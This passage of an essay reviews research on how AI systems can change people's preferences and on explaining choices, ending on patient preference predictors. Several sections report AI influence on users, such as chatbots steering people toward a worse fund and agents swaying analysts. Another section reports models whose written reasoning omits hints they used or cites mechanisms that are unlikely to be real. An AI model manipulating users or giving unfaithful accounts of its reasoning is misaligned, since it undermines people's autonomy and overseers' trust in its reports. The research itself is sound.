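If a system will influence people anyway, its designers need a way to decide which influence counts as success. Micah Carroll and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by extending the framework behind inverse reinforcement learning. In that framework, a person normally has one fixed reward function. In their version, her preferences are part of the changing state of the world, so the system's actions can change both her situation and what she wants.

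The value of what happens at step t is then r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), where s is the situation, a is the system's action and θ is a set of preferences. The designer has to choose whether θ represents the person's preferences at the start, at each moment or at the end.

Suppose a woman enjoys documentaries and would rate each week of watching them at 6. A streaming service could instead show her clips designed to make her angry. She would rate the first week of clips at 3, but by the second week her tastes would have changed and she would rate the clips at 10. With her new tastes, she would also rate the first week at 10.

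| Preferences used as the standard | Two weeks of documentaries | Two weeks of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Current at each moment | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| Final | 6 + 6 = 12 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Judging the service by her initial preferences protects her in this case. Judging it by her current or final preferences rewards it for giving her tastes that it can easily satisfy. The reward is greatest under her final preferences, because they are also used to judge how the service treated her before she changed.

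A different case can have the same scores. A man spends his evenings drinking alone and rates each week at 6. An assistant could encourage him to join a choir, which he would rate at 3 in the first week and at 10 once he had come to love singing. His initial preferences favor drinking alone, so by that standard the assistant shouldn't encourage him to join. No formula that uses only these scores can recommend the choir and reject the clips. Pettigrew's weights for different selves wouldn't help, because the same weights would give the same result in both cases. Carroll and colleagues concluded that every standard they compared either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious.

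Momentary approval is also a poor guide in real conversations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied exchanges that might weaken users' control over their own beliefs or actions. Users tended to rate these exchanges favourably at the time, but poorly when they seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. Training a model only on immediate ratings would therefore reward exchanges that people later regretted.

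### Are preferences the right target?

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that it is a mistake to treat preferences as basic. They object that designing a system simply to satisfy one person's preferences assumes that those preferences are fixed, complete and independent of context and other people. If the preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what satisfying them would mean.

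They also think that people construct preferences from reasons and values. A reward function might record that the man prefers drinking to singing, but not that he drinks because he is lonely and assumes no choir would want him. A friend would think about these reasons before suggesting the choir.

Tan and colleagues accept that a reward function can be adequate for a narrow task in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. They propose judging a general-purpose assistant's conduct by the ideal of a good assistant, and having the people it affects agree on the details. We already judge doctors somewhat like this. A doctor who frightened a patient into an operation would have acted wrongly even if the patient was grateful afterwards.

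The proposal distinguishes the choir from the clips, which the scores could not do. But it requires agreement on what a good assistant would do, and people may disagree about this as much as about anything else. If the man were content to spend his evenings alone, people would disagree about whether the assistant's encouragement was kind or intrusive.

### Emotional conversations and the next choice of listener

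Several experiments in 2026 tested whether AI systems change people's preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. They then randomly assigned each participant a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of the answer. The AI partner was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another, and the human partner was another participant. The analysis covered 944 people, of whom 529 talked to an AI and 415 to a person.

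People in these experiments and a related survey expected a human listener to be 0.43 standard deviations more supportive than an AI, but also 0.71 standard deviations more judgmental. After talking, only those who had chosen an AI rated it as more supportive than a human. But talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had originally asked for a person.

This shift may reflect learning more than a change in values. Someone who expects a chatbot to be useless and finds it helpful has corrected a belief, but may still want the same things from a listener. The human partners were also untrained strangers, so the result is weak evidence of how an AI compares with a close friend.

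In a longer study, carried out with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal. The move away from people is harder to explain as learning, since talking to an AI provides no new evidence about how friends listen. Perhaps participants began comparing their friends with an AI that is always available. The study measured whom people said they would prefer to talk to, which may differ from whom they actually choose when something goes wrong.

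### A shift that faded by the next task

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, looked at values more directly. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas faced by other people, and to fill in a standard questionnaire about their own values after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, some participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value.

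People who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal goals, such as success, relative to social ones than people who had only read the text. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who talked to a model would have scored higher than about 64 to 70 per cent of those who only read the text. By the third dilemma, which everyone answered without AI, the difference was close to zero.

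Participants' opinions of the model did not predict how much they shifted. Designers of a decision aid therefore couldn't rely on users to notice this kind of influence. The experiment doesn't show whether the shift would have changed a decision in the participants' own lives, because they were advising strangers.

### Agents that narrow what people get

Some AI systems now choose on a person's behalf, which can change what she gets even if her tastes stay the same. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) used over 110,000 real decisions by 1,000 American Facebook users to follow pages, such as a singer's or a newspaper's. The researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o two pages that the same person already followed and asked which one to follow next. A personalised version also received the person's age, gender, ten other pages she followed and a short profile based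 on her posts.

The researchers compared the agents' selections with random picks from the same pairs. The generic agent favoured popular pages, which made people's selections less distinctive by 0.21 standard deviations. Personalisation reduced this effect to 0.08. But the personalised agent's range of topics was 0.31 standard deviations narrower than random picking, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent.

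Each person had chosen to follow both pages in every pair, so the agent could hardly pick a wrong one. The selections were still narrower as a whole, which shows that a set of choices can fail to represent a person even when each choice suits her.

Suppose a woman picks a comedy 60 per cent of the time and a thriller 40 per cent. An agent that always picks a comedy will match her choice 60 per cent of the time, while one that picks at random in the same proportions will match it only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An agent built for accuracy will therefore never pick a thriller. If the service then records the agent's picks as her own, her history will soon contain only comedies, and the agent will seem to predict her perfectly even though her tastes haven't changed.

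In a second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from catalogues of 150, and the researchers compared their 12,097 choices with those of AI agents. The generic agent's selections were 2.20 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own, but somewhat more varied. The personalised agent's selections were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than people's own and about as evenly spread across categories such as action and drama. But the items it chose were 0.18 standard deviations more similar to one another, based on numerical representations of them. Personalisation therefore doesn't always make different people's choices more alike, and the narrowing within each person's selection was modest.

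Participants in this study saw the catalogue in random order, in an order set by ChatGPT or in one it personalised for them. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. Handing over the choice had much larger effects than receiving a sorted list. Neither study followed people afterwards to see whether their tastes had narrowed too.

### Experts who adopted the agent's view

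In October 2026, Anthropic published *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin on people who work with an AI agent but keep the final decision. The researchers gave 50 professional analysts a set of data and asked for a policy recommendation. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, 2026). They made four decisions that each had two defensible answers, such as whether to measure a farm's productivity by its harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that answer. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

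The analysts chose the agent's side 86 per cent of the time. About 86 per cent chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14 per cent when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Someone who knew only how the coin had landed could have predicted most of the analysts' decisions. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance.

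This is strong evidence of influence, since only the coin determined which side the agent took. But the decisions were about methods of analysis, not personal values. The researchers had also deliberately strengthened the agent's leanings, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. According to the same report, analysts who worked with AI were faster and made fewer serious errors, so deferring to the agent had benefits too.

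AI advice doesn't always have such effects. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. People may have firmer views about giving away their money than about how to measure a harvest. An adviser that argues for one side, as the agent did in Anthropic's experiment, is also likely to influence people more than one that doesn't.

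### How long do the changes last?

The clearest evidence of lasting change comes from systems designed to change people's minds. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Teng and colleagues in which a chatbot was instructed to shift people's moral judgments. Five-minute conversations with it changed those judgments for two weeks, while neutral conversations had no effect. In another experiment, described by Tomašev and colleagues, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Those are beliefs about facts, however, which are easier to correct with evidence than a person's view of what matters.

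There is much less evidence that ordinary use permanently changes people's values. The shift that Rahman and colleagues found had almost disappeared one task later. The 28-day study found a longer-term change, but participants talked to the AI every day, and the change affected whom they chose to talk to more than their values in general. The studies of agents and analysts measured individual decisions, so they can't show whether any preference lasted.

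A temporary change can still have permanent results. If a conversation raises our patient's v from 0.6 to 0.7 for an hour, and she signs the consent form for surgery during that hour, she will lose her larynx even if v returns to 0.6 by evening. Acting on the change may also make it last. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

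### Friends and teachers change preferences too

One could reply that none of this is unique to AI. A friend takes us climbing and we come to love it, and a teacher may give a pupil a lifelong taste for poetry. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately encourage values such as fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. If all such influence were wrong, we would have to object to most of education.

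The reply is right that changing someone's preferences isn't wrong in itself, but it leaves open which ways of doing so are acceptable. A friend usually cares about us, and we can usually tell what she is trying to do. A company may instead train its system to increase sales or viewing time. A single model can also nudge millions of people in the same direction, whereas their friends' influences would partly cancel out.

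Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible change from manipulation, partly by asking what the person thinks of the change. People have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wishes he didn't want cigarettes, and about how their preferences form. Someone might welcome being persuaded by good arguments but object to subliminal messages, even if both led her to the same view. Franklin and colleagues draw on work in law and philosophy that calls influence manipulative if it bypasses people's capacity for reflective choice. They also think influence should serve the person's own interests and goals.

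Kanwal and Tran propose managing the whole course of a person's preferences. They want the changes to be coherent, based on accurate information, endorsed by the person on reflection and protected from manipulation. They also want the person to remain able to direct her own life when nobody can be sure what is best for her. These criteria would exclude the clips that made the woman angry, because the clips served the company and she would presumably have objected beforehand. But coherence could count against the choir, or any other sharp break with a person's past. Endorsement on reflection is also weak protection if the system has influenced the reflection.

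Telling people about the influence isn't enough either. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as effective when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers also steered people, but less effectively.

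For our patient, the most practical of these criteria may be her preferences about how her preferences form, because she can state them before anyone tries to influence her. She can't know whether she would be glad to have become someone who puts v at 0.8, but she can say that she is willing to hear survival figures and meet former patients, including some who regret the operation. She can also say that she doesn't want a program to choose which former patients she meets based on the treatment it has predicted for her.

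## Can an AI system explain why someone chose as they did?

Suppose a program correctly predicted that our patient would choose radiotherapy, and her partner wants to know why she did. The program may only be able to show which facts in its records raised the probability it gave to that choice, and those facts may have had nothing to do with her decision.

### Three things people call an explanation

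An explanation of a choice can describe what caused it, the person's reasons for it, or the facts that led a program to predict it. All three answers in the table could be true of our patient at once.

| What it describes | Possible answer | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the choice | Her surgeon described radiotherapy last, when she was tired | Reverse the order for some patients and see whether more of them choose surgery |
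| Her reasons | She wants to go on teaching in her own voice | Ask her, and ask what she would choose if she were about to retire |
| What drove the prediction | Her age and postcode | Change them in the program's input and see whether the prediction changes |

A reason for a choice can also be a cause of it, and usually is when someone thinks the decision through. But a patient can have an excellent reason for her choice that didn't affect it, because she would have followed her surgeon's advice anyway.

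The last row is the easiest for a computer to produce. Suppose that 20 per cent of all patients choose radiotherapy. The program estimates our patient's chance of choosing it as 0.40 from her age alone, 0.60 from her postcode alone and 0.85 from both. A common way of dividing the credit, called Shapley values, averages what each fact adds over every order in which the program could receive them. Her age adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its share is 0.225. Her postcode adds 0.40 or 0.45, so its share is 0.425. The two shares add up to 0.65, the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.85.

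This explains the prediction exactly but contains no information about v, the value she puts on life without her voice. People in her area may choose radiotherapy because the clinic is close and the treatment takes many visits, or because a local doctor recommends it. Her postcode would then hint at something that might have influenced her too. But the program would give the same 0.85 for a neighbour of the same age whose v is 0.9 and who misheard the odds.

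### Can people report what influenced them?

We can ask people why they chose as they did, but psychologists have argued for decades about how reliable their answers are. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) claimed in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't report accurately on what influenced their judgments, and that even their correct reports don't come from observing their own minds.

In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered, and many looked worried by the question.

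Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by consulting their ideas about what usually causes a choice. Quality is a plausible reason for liking stockings, and position isn't. As evidence, they describe an experiment in which 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* where a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the scene without it predicted nearly the same effect. They couldn't have been reporting their own experience of the description, so both groups were probably relying on a shared theory.

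If this applies to our patient, she would mention her voice because it is an obvious reason to refuse the operation. Her partner could have guessed that reason without asking her.

However, the studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. The researchers deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The shoppers also had no real difference in quality to report, whereas our patient's treatments differ in ways she cares about. And we can't tell which shoppers position influenced, because about a quarter would have taken the right-hand pair even if position had no effect.

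### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

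People noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time. The figure rises to at most 26 per cent if we count everything they said later, including in an interview after the experiment. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice choice blindness. People explained why they had chosen the swapped photographs with as much detail, emotion and confidence as they did for the ones they had chosen. Some mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had, so it can't have been the reason for their original choice. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling.

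People may notice many more swaps than they mention. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer. Eight times, the computer showed them the picture they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. They reported 56 per cent of these swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the deception and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet, they correctly identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, as pupils tend to when people are surprised.

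A second experiment used black-and-white faces, as most earlier studies did, and its 23 participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, which may explain some of the difference. Identifying a swap later is also indirect evidence that someone noticed it when it happened, because they could just be remembering their original choice.

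Another study suggests that people keep their original opinion even when they don't notice that their rating was changed. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how sympathetic faces looked, then altered three of each person's ratings by three points out of ten. People missed the change in nearly 41 per cent of cases. But when they learned that some ratings had been altered and tried to recall their own, they gave the false rating only 3 per cent of the time.

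These results are more reassuring about what people know than about what they say. Ten people in the first experiment by Grassi and colleagues never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen, and nine had assumed that the swaps were part of the experiment. A program that read their explanations would record false reasons whether they had fooled themselves or were just cooperating.

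People seem harder to fool about things they know well or care about. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85 per cent of swaps. Our patient would surely notice if the hospital prepared her for the wrong treatment, but she could still be mistaken about why she chose the treatment she did.

### When people's own accounts are accurate

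People explain their choices much better when researchers ask how much weight they gave to features they could see. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes that varied in nine ways, including size, kitchen quality and traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

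In two studies of homes, the correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86. About half of the participants relied on a single feature, which makes a high correlation easy to achieve, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. The correlation was 0.57 when people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

Participants might have worked out their weights by remembering their own choices, as an outsider could. To check this, Morris and colleagues showed all of a participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for an accurate estimate of the weights. The observers were less accurate than the participants, so the participants probably had some information that wasn't in the record of their choices.

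The participants were less good at describing how they had combined the features. Some had used shortcuts, such as considering only the most important feature. Those who had used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't, so many of the reports were wrong.

These findings are compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues asked people about features the researchers had already listed, while Nisbett and Wilson studied influences that hardly anyone would think of. Our patient can therefore probably say whether her voice mattered more to her than swallowing, but she may not know that the order of the surgeon's descriptions affected her. Her report may also be less accurate than the reports about homes, because she has made her choice only once.

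### Extracting reasons from what people write

Researchers used to avoid written explanations partly because someone had to read and classify them all, which language models can now do. *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff, 2026) starts with 47 reasons for preferring one lottery to another, each written as both a sentence and a mathematical rule.

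One of their problems offers a choice between a 0.1 per cent chance of €6,000 and a 0.2 per cent chance of €3,000. Both lotteries are worth €6 on average. Someone who wants the largest possible prize should choose the first, and someone who wants the better chance of winning should choose the second. The rules specify exactly which choice each reason implies, so the researchers could check whether a person's stated reasons matched her choice.

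Researchers asked 86 people to choose between lotteries in 20 problems and explain each choice in their own words, typically in about 27 words. The language model Qwen3-235B-A22B then rated from 0 to 100 its confidence that the person had used each of 47 possible reasons. The researchers kept the reasons that scored at least 80, usually about seven per choice, and worked out which lottery most of these reasons favoured. This matched the person's choice 95 per cent of the time.

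The match is good evidence that the model read the explanations correctly, but weaker evidence that the stated reasons produced the choices. People wrote their explanations after choosing, and would naturally mention whatever favoured the lottery they had taken. A participant fooled by the card trick could pass the same kind of test, because the reasons he invents fit the photograph he is holding.

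Fuławka and colleagues also ran a harder test, using the reasons from some choices to predict others. They compared the reasons the model found in people's explanations with all the reasons consistent with their choices. Predictions based on the explanations were as accurate or up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate, and they used fewer reasons (effectively about 25 instead of 40). The explanations therefore seem to contain some information about how people decide that is hard to get from the choices alone.

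But the reasons depended much more on the problem than on the person. Predictions based on the reasons people gave for the same problem were right 76.3 per cent of the time, slightly better than two versions of prospect theory (73.1 and 74.8 per cent). Predictions based on the reasons the same person gave for other problems were right 65.1 per cent of the time, no better than predictions that pooled everyone's reasons for all the problems.

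If medical choices were like choices between lotteries, a program would learn more about our patient's decision from other patients facing the same treatments than from her explanations of other decisions. But people probably disagree more about the value of a voice than about the value of €3,000, so medical choices may be different. In TU Dresden's *New TUD study* (2026), Fuławka suggests that people's explanations may be especially useful for complex decisions, including medical ones. That is plausible, but his experiment tested only lotteries.

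Explaining a choice afterwards also gives people time to revise their reasons. Speaking while deciding leaves less room for hindsight. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* analyses 44,038 transcripts of people speaking while they made risky choices. Language models that read the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models and neural networks did. But if someone says "I'll take the safe one", a model can easily predict the choice without explaining it.

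### Using a good predictor to find a readable theory

An explanation can also be a simple rule that fits many people's choices, whether or not those people could state it. Any simple rule will get some choices wrong, and it is hard to tell which errors come from the rule and which come from people's inconsistency.

A flexible model trained on many choices can help researchers improve a rule meant to explain those choices. Suppose the rule predicts that 50 per cent of people will take option A, while the flexible model predicts 80 per cent. If the flexible model has been accurate on similar choices, the rule is probably missing something. If both predict 50 per cent and a particular person takes A, there may be nothing more to find. Researchers examine the largest differences between the two sets of predictions, revise the rule and compare again. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed this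 method in 2020 and called it scientific regret minimization.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur, their model trained on ten million choices, in this way. In the experiment they studied, people chose between two products after seeing how several experts of differing reliability had rated them. The researchers gave the data to a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which proposed a two-step rule in which people take the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

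Centaur predicted people's choices better than the rule did. When Binz and colleagues examined the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, they found that people sometimes followed the most reliable expert against the majority. They revised the rule so that both considerations always counted, each with its own weight. The revised rule fitted the choices about as well as Centaur and was still short enough to read.

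A theory found this way can inherit the predictor's faults. If Centaur relies partly on people's habit of pressing the same key, as its critics believe, researchers who revise a rule to match its predictions may add a term for repeated key presses. The rule would then fit laboratory data better but be no help in explaining a decision made only once. The method also can't reveal an influence that the flexible model has also missed.

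Other researchers have automated more of the search. In 2025, Castro and colleagues had a language model write short computer programs to predict the choices of people, rats and fruit flies in simple games with rewards. They kept the programs that predicted best and had the language model improve them. The best programs predicted more accurately than the leading models scientists had written by hand. The same year, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar used neural networks with only one to four units. These often predicted choices better than standard models, and were small enough that a researcher could plot how each win or loss changed the network's state.

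A short program is easier to check than a network with billions of parameters, but it may still be the wrong explanation. Several rules can fit the same choices, so researchers need new experiments in which the rules' predictions differ to tell them apart. A rule discovered from these games also couldn't contain our patient's v, because the experimenter sets the rewards.

### How people say they allocate a kidney

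Kidney allocation is a better test of whether simple models can explain values, because people disagree about what should count. Most models of these judgments give each feature of a patient a fixed weight and add up the results. In 2025, Keswani and colleagues published twenty interviews in which people explained how they reasoned about who should receive a kidney.

A fixed set of weights leaves out much of what the interviewees described. They decided in different ways, including by using shortcuts that let them ignore some of the information. Some changed their minds, and some lacked confidence in their answers because they wanted missing facts about the patients. A model that always outputs a verdict would make the unsure interviewees look more certain than they were.

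Some of the same researchers, in work led by Cousins, then designed models that could follow people's decision rules more closely. These models first account for how each person interprets a feature when comparing two patients. They then combine the results with a standard formula such as Bradley-Terry, the one used earlier to infer how much a woman prefers tea to coffee. In the kidney task, the new models predicted people's choices as well as or better than earlier models.

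An invented example shows why the interpretation step matters. Suppose one patient would gain 25 years of life and has one dependant, while another would gain 20 years and has two. A simple model gives each year a weight of 0.1 and each dependant a weight of 0.5. The first patient's five extra years and the second patient's extra dependant each add 0.5 to that patient's score, so the model predicts an even split.

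But the person making the choice may care only about whether a patient has any dependants at all. Both patients do, so for her only the extra years count. With the same formula, she should favour the first patient about 62 per cent of the time:

P = exp(0.5) / [exp(0.5) + 1] ≈ 0.62

The two models give the same prediction whenever one patient has a single dependant and the other has none. If the training data contained only such pairs, the models would be equally accurate, but at most one would explain her choices. Interviews can suggest which rule to test, but the choice-blindness experiments show that researchers should still check whether people follow the rules they describe.

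### Does a language model's stated reason explain its prediction?

A language model can generate a fluent reason for any prediction. Our patient's partner might read that the patient will probably choose radiotherapy "because she is a teacher and her voice is central to her life". A faithful explanation states what actually produced a choice or a model's output. A reason can be faithful to the model's prediction without being faithful to the patient's choice.

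Training a model to predict choices well doesn't ensure that it gives the true reasons for a choice. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for accurately predicting people's choices between gambles. A model could therefore earn its reward even if the reasoning it wrote out was false.

Zhu and colleagues also listed the psychological mechanisms that came up repeatedly in one trained model's reasoning. Some are well established, such as judging outcomes from a reference point. It is odd, though, that the list includes "delay discounting", which means valuing later rewards less, and "choice overload", which happens when people face too many options. Their sample problem has no delay and only two options, a 50 per cent chance of $2 or a certain $1. Citing these two mechanisms may have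 helped the model predict well, but they are unlikely to be why people chose as they did.

A model's written reasoning can also look complete while leaving out things that influenced its answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and the questions had correct answers, so the figures may not hold for a current model predicting someone's choice.

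Models can sometimes report accurately how much weight they give to different features when making a choice. Feedbagel's *LLMs Can Describe Their Own Internal Decision-Making Processes, New Research Shows* (2025) summarises experiments in which researchers trained GPT-4o to choose between flats, loans or holidays using particular weights for their features. The model could then report those weights, and further training made its reports more accurate, even for kinds of decisions that weren't in the training. This resembles what Morris and colleagues found in people. But the model was describing its own choices between options with clear features, which may be easier than describing how it predicted another person's choices.

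We can test a stated reason by changing the model's input. Suppose the model gives our patient a 0.85 chance of choosing radiotherapy, and the stated reason is that she teaches. If we change "teacher" to "accountant" and the prediction falls only to 0.84, her job had little effect on the prediction. If we restore her job, change her postcode and get 0.60, the postcode mattered much more, even though it wasn't in the stated reason. It is best to change several facts together as well as one at a time, because the model may have inferred that her voice matters to her from another fact, such as her membership of a choir.

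Suppose instead that the prediction falls to 0.30 when her job is changed to accountant. Then the stated reason probably reflects how the model made its prediction, and her partner has learned that the model predicts teachers will protect their voices. That may be generally true of teachers but wrong about her, since she could have refused surgery because her father died during an operation. To find out, somebody would have to ask her, ideally before she decides, what she would choose if she were retiring next month and what she would choose if the operation carried no risk of death.

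## Can AI predict what patients who cannot speak for themselves would want?

Suppose our patient has a stroke while she is having radiotherapy, falls into a coma and may need cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), an attempt to restart a stopped heart. She may have written an advance directive, a document saying which treatments she would want if she lost the capacity to decide. Most people never write one, and those who do can't foresee every situation. Doctors then usually turn to a surrogate, often the patient's partner or another close relative. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) report in *I Wish I Knew* that surrogates play a part in more than three quarters of end-of-life situations.

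In much of the United States, surrogates are supposed to use substituted judgment, making the decision the patient would have made. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) gives the example of a surrogate deciding whether a comatose patient should have dialysis. What the surrogate would choose for himself is irrelevant. The main alternative, the best-interests standard, is to choose whatever best promotes the patient's well-being. Because substituted judgment requires surrogates to predict what the patient would choose, researchers can compare their predictions with those of computer programs.

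### How often are surrogates right?

Researchers cannot check a surrogate's decision against an unconscious patient's wishes, so they ask people who can still make their own decisions what they would want in imagined situations. They then ask each person's surrogate to predict the answers. In one example, participants were asked to imagine that a stroke had left them in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake, and to say whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped.

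Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates correctly predicted patients' answers about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and doctors did even worse in several studies.

Talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy in that review, but the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review of predictions about patients with impaired thinking, found a median accuracy of 71 per cent. It includes a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate, and one of 60 pairs in which listening to the patient talk about her values with a researcher improved accuracy.

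Many people overestimate how well they know their partner's wishes. Meier and colleagues compared the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over with their partners' predictions. Partners predicted between 35 and 81 per cent of answers correctly, depending on the question, yet more than 80 per cent of people felt they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. Earlier research suggests that surrogates make errors partly because they often assume the patient wants what they would want themselves.

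### Why 68 per cent needs a baseline

In an invented example, 70 out of 100 patients would want CPR, and surrogates are right about 68 of the 100. The surrogates do slightly worse than a baseline of always answering "yes". The two also make different mistakes, because the baseline is never wrong about a patient who would want CPR, and the surrogates sometimes are.

| | Right about the 70 who want CPR | Right about the 30 who don't | Total right |
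|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Surrogates | 52 | 16 | 68 |

The surrogates spare 16 people a resuscitation they don't want, but deny it to 18 who want it. The total doesn't show whether this is better than always answering "yes", because that depends on how bad each mistake is.

Researchers often use a measure called kappa to adjust for agreement that would occur by chance:

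kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the predictions would match if the surrogates gave the same number of "yes" answers but assigned them at random. In the example, it is 0.66 × 0.70 + 0.34 × 0.30, or about 0.56, so kappa is about 0.27 for the surrogates and 0 for the rule.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted with 96 per cent accuracy whether 200 patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug for an imagined stroke. But 195 of the patients said yes, so always answering "yes" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five who refused, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.18. When the alternative was a procedure to remove the clot, they were 87 per cent accurate but identified only two of the 19 patients who wanted it.

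### Predicting from similar patients

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a simple rule based on public opinion could predict patients' wishes as accurately as surrogates do. Surveys suggested that most Americans consider life without the ability to reason, remember or communicate no better than death, but that many would accept treatment for even a 1 per cent chance of a life they found acceptable. The rule therefore predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering those abilities, and would otherwise refuse it.

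The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent in the same scenarios. These scenarios were probably easier than the ones the researchers left out. Many gave no exact odds, so the researchers had to decide whether a description such as "unlikely" counted as hopeless. The result is still striking, because the rule used no information about the individual, while the surrogates knew the patient.

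Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a proposal for a patient preference predictor. As Funer and Hempeler (2026) explain in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, it would begin with a large survey asking people about their background, health, values and experiences, and what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a patient with similar characteristics would be to want a given treatment. For instance, if 90 per cent of people like the patient would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia when they had advanced Alzheimer's disease, her doctors and family would have some evidence that she would too.

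### The first machine-learning test

The first predictor of this kind built with machine learning appeared in 2025. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained three models:

- a simple model, which used demographic facts
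- a clinical model, which used information likely to be in electronic health records
- a personalised model, which added more detailed information about the individual's preferences

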